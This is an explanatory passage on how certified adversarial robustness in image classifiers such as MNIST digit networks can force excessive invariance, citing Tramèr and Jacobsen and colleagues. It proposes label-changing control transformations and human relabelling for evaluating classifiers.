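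A network from another group is certified for ε = 0.4, which means it has been proved that no change within this bound can alter its correct answer on at least 87 per cent of the test digits. The network gave the original label to 96 per cent of the automatic edits but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with them on 12 per cent. A classifier that never changed its answer would also agree with people on 63 and 12 per cent, since people relabelled 37 per cent of the automatic edits and 88 per cent of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now label differently.

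### Why a large enough bound forces such errors

For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that changes its true class. If a classifier labels the original correctly and keeps that label under every edit up to some ε larger than ε*, it must mislabel the image produced by that smallest edit. Better training can't prevent this error, because a classifier that labeled the edited image correctly would not be robust up to ε.

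Robustness at ε = 0.5 limits accuracy. The average of any two images differs from each of them by at most 0.5 in every pixel, so a classifier that is robust at this bound on both images must give them the same label as their average. If one image is a 3 and the other an 8, the classifier must misclassify at least one.

If each pixel in a black-and-white digit changes by at most ε = 0.4, a classifier can still recover the original. Black pixels stay at or below 0.4 and white pixels at or above 0.6, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them. But a person can see strokes at both 0.4 and 0.6 against a black background, and together they may form a different digit. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier with this cut-off, which is highly robust to pixel changes but can treat a picture of a 4 as identical to a picture of a 1.

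Choosing a smaller bound protects the images with the smallest ε*, but it leaves the classifier vulnerable to larger changes that a person would consider harmless. This tradeoff would disappear if the measure of size always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since a program could then give any image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

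Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the errors because MNIST contains few half-grey digits. MNIST also has features that are stable and predictive but irrelevant, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and survives changes of 0.4. In a simplified version of the problem, one feature, equal to ±½, defines the true class, and a second, equal to ±1, happens to match it in 95 per cent of the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 95 per cent accurate under any change of up to 0.99 per feature, but a change of just over 0.5 in the first feature can reverse the true class.

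### How far the objection reaches

The strongest results come from MNIST, where the bounds cover much of the pixel range. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies where changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Some defences aim for 32/255, which is large enough that labels can change. These results don't show that the 8/255 networks of Kamath and colleagues are excessively invariant, and those networks' lower agreement under rotation is a separate problem.

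Another result seems to show the opposite. Tramèr and colleagues note that other researchers found it hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same logits in a robust network, but easy in an ordinary one. The two findings are compatible because a small edit may change a robust network's logits without changing the label it assigns, and the digit experiment considers only the label.

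When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to pixel adversarial training on MNIST, the networks' labels for the edited digits matched people's labels more often. With large pixel bounds, these networks still did worse than an undefended one. Rotation invariance therefore doesn't have to make a classifier insensitive to the object, as long as the rotations in training preserve the label.

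### When orientation or brightness carries the label

Whether a high invariance score predicts accuracy depends on the task. A quarter turn makes no difference to a photograph of a coin, but it makes a standing person appear to be lying down, so invariance to that turn would be a fault in a system that detects falls. Similarly, a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the right, as in the rare condition dextrocardia, so a program that screens for dextrocardia must not treat the original and mirrored images as equivalent.

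Brightness can matter in the same way. On a CT scan, it records how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Fresh bleeding in the brain usually looks brighter than the tissue around it, while damage from a blocked artery usually looks darker. If a test reversed the contrast of such a region, a classifier would score higher for keeping its answer, even though confusing these two conditions is dangerous.

### Adding changes that should alter the answer

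A tester can guard against this with controls, which are transformations that change the true label in a known way. For digits, the main test might use rotations of up to 30 degrees, and the controls might rotate 6s and 9s by 180 degrees. The tester takes the control images that the classifier labelled correctly before the change and records whether the classifier now gives the correct new label, the old label or another label. The next table shows three invented classifiers.

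| Classifier | Label agreement, up to 30° | New label after half turn | Old label kept | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| B | 98% | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Always "6" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A ranks last on label agreement alone, but it is the only classifier that responds properly to the half turn. Counting only images classified correctly before the turn prevents the classifier in the last row, which always answers "6", from getting credit for every upside-down 9. The third-label column separates two kinds of failure. An unchanged label points to excessive invariance, while a third label may mean that the shape was unfamiliar, because an upside-down 6 does not look quite like a natural 9.

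The controls should be about as large as the harmless changes. Otherwise, a classifier could pass just by reacting to the size of the change. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by a total distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognize. A tester can use both versions of each photograph and count how often the replacement changes the classifier's probabilities more than the noise does.

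When the new label isn't obvious, several people should assign it without seeing the original. Mixing in unmodified images, as in the MNIST study, shows whether they are labelling carefully. Images they disagree on belong in neither group, because there is no right answer to judge the classifier against.
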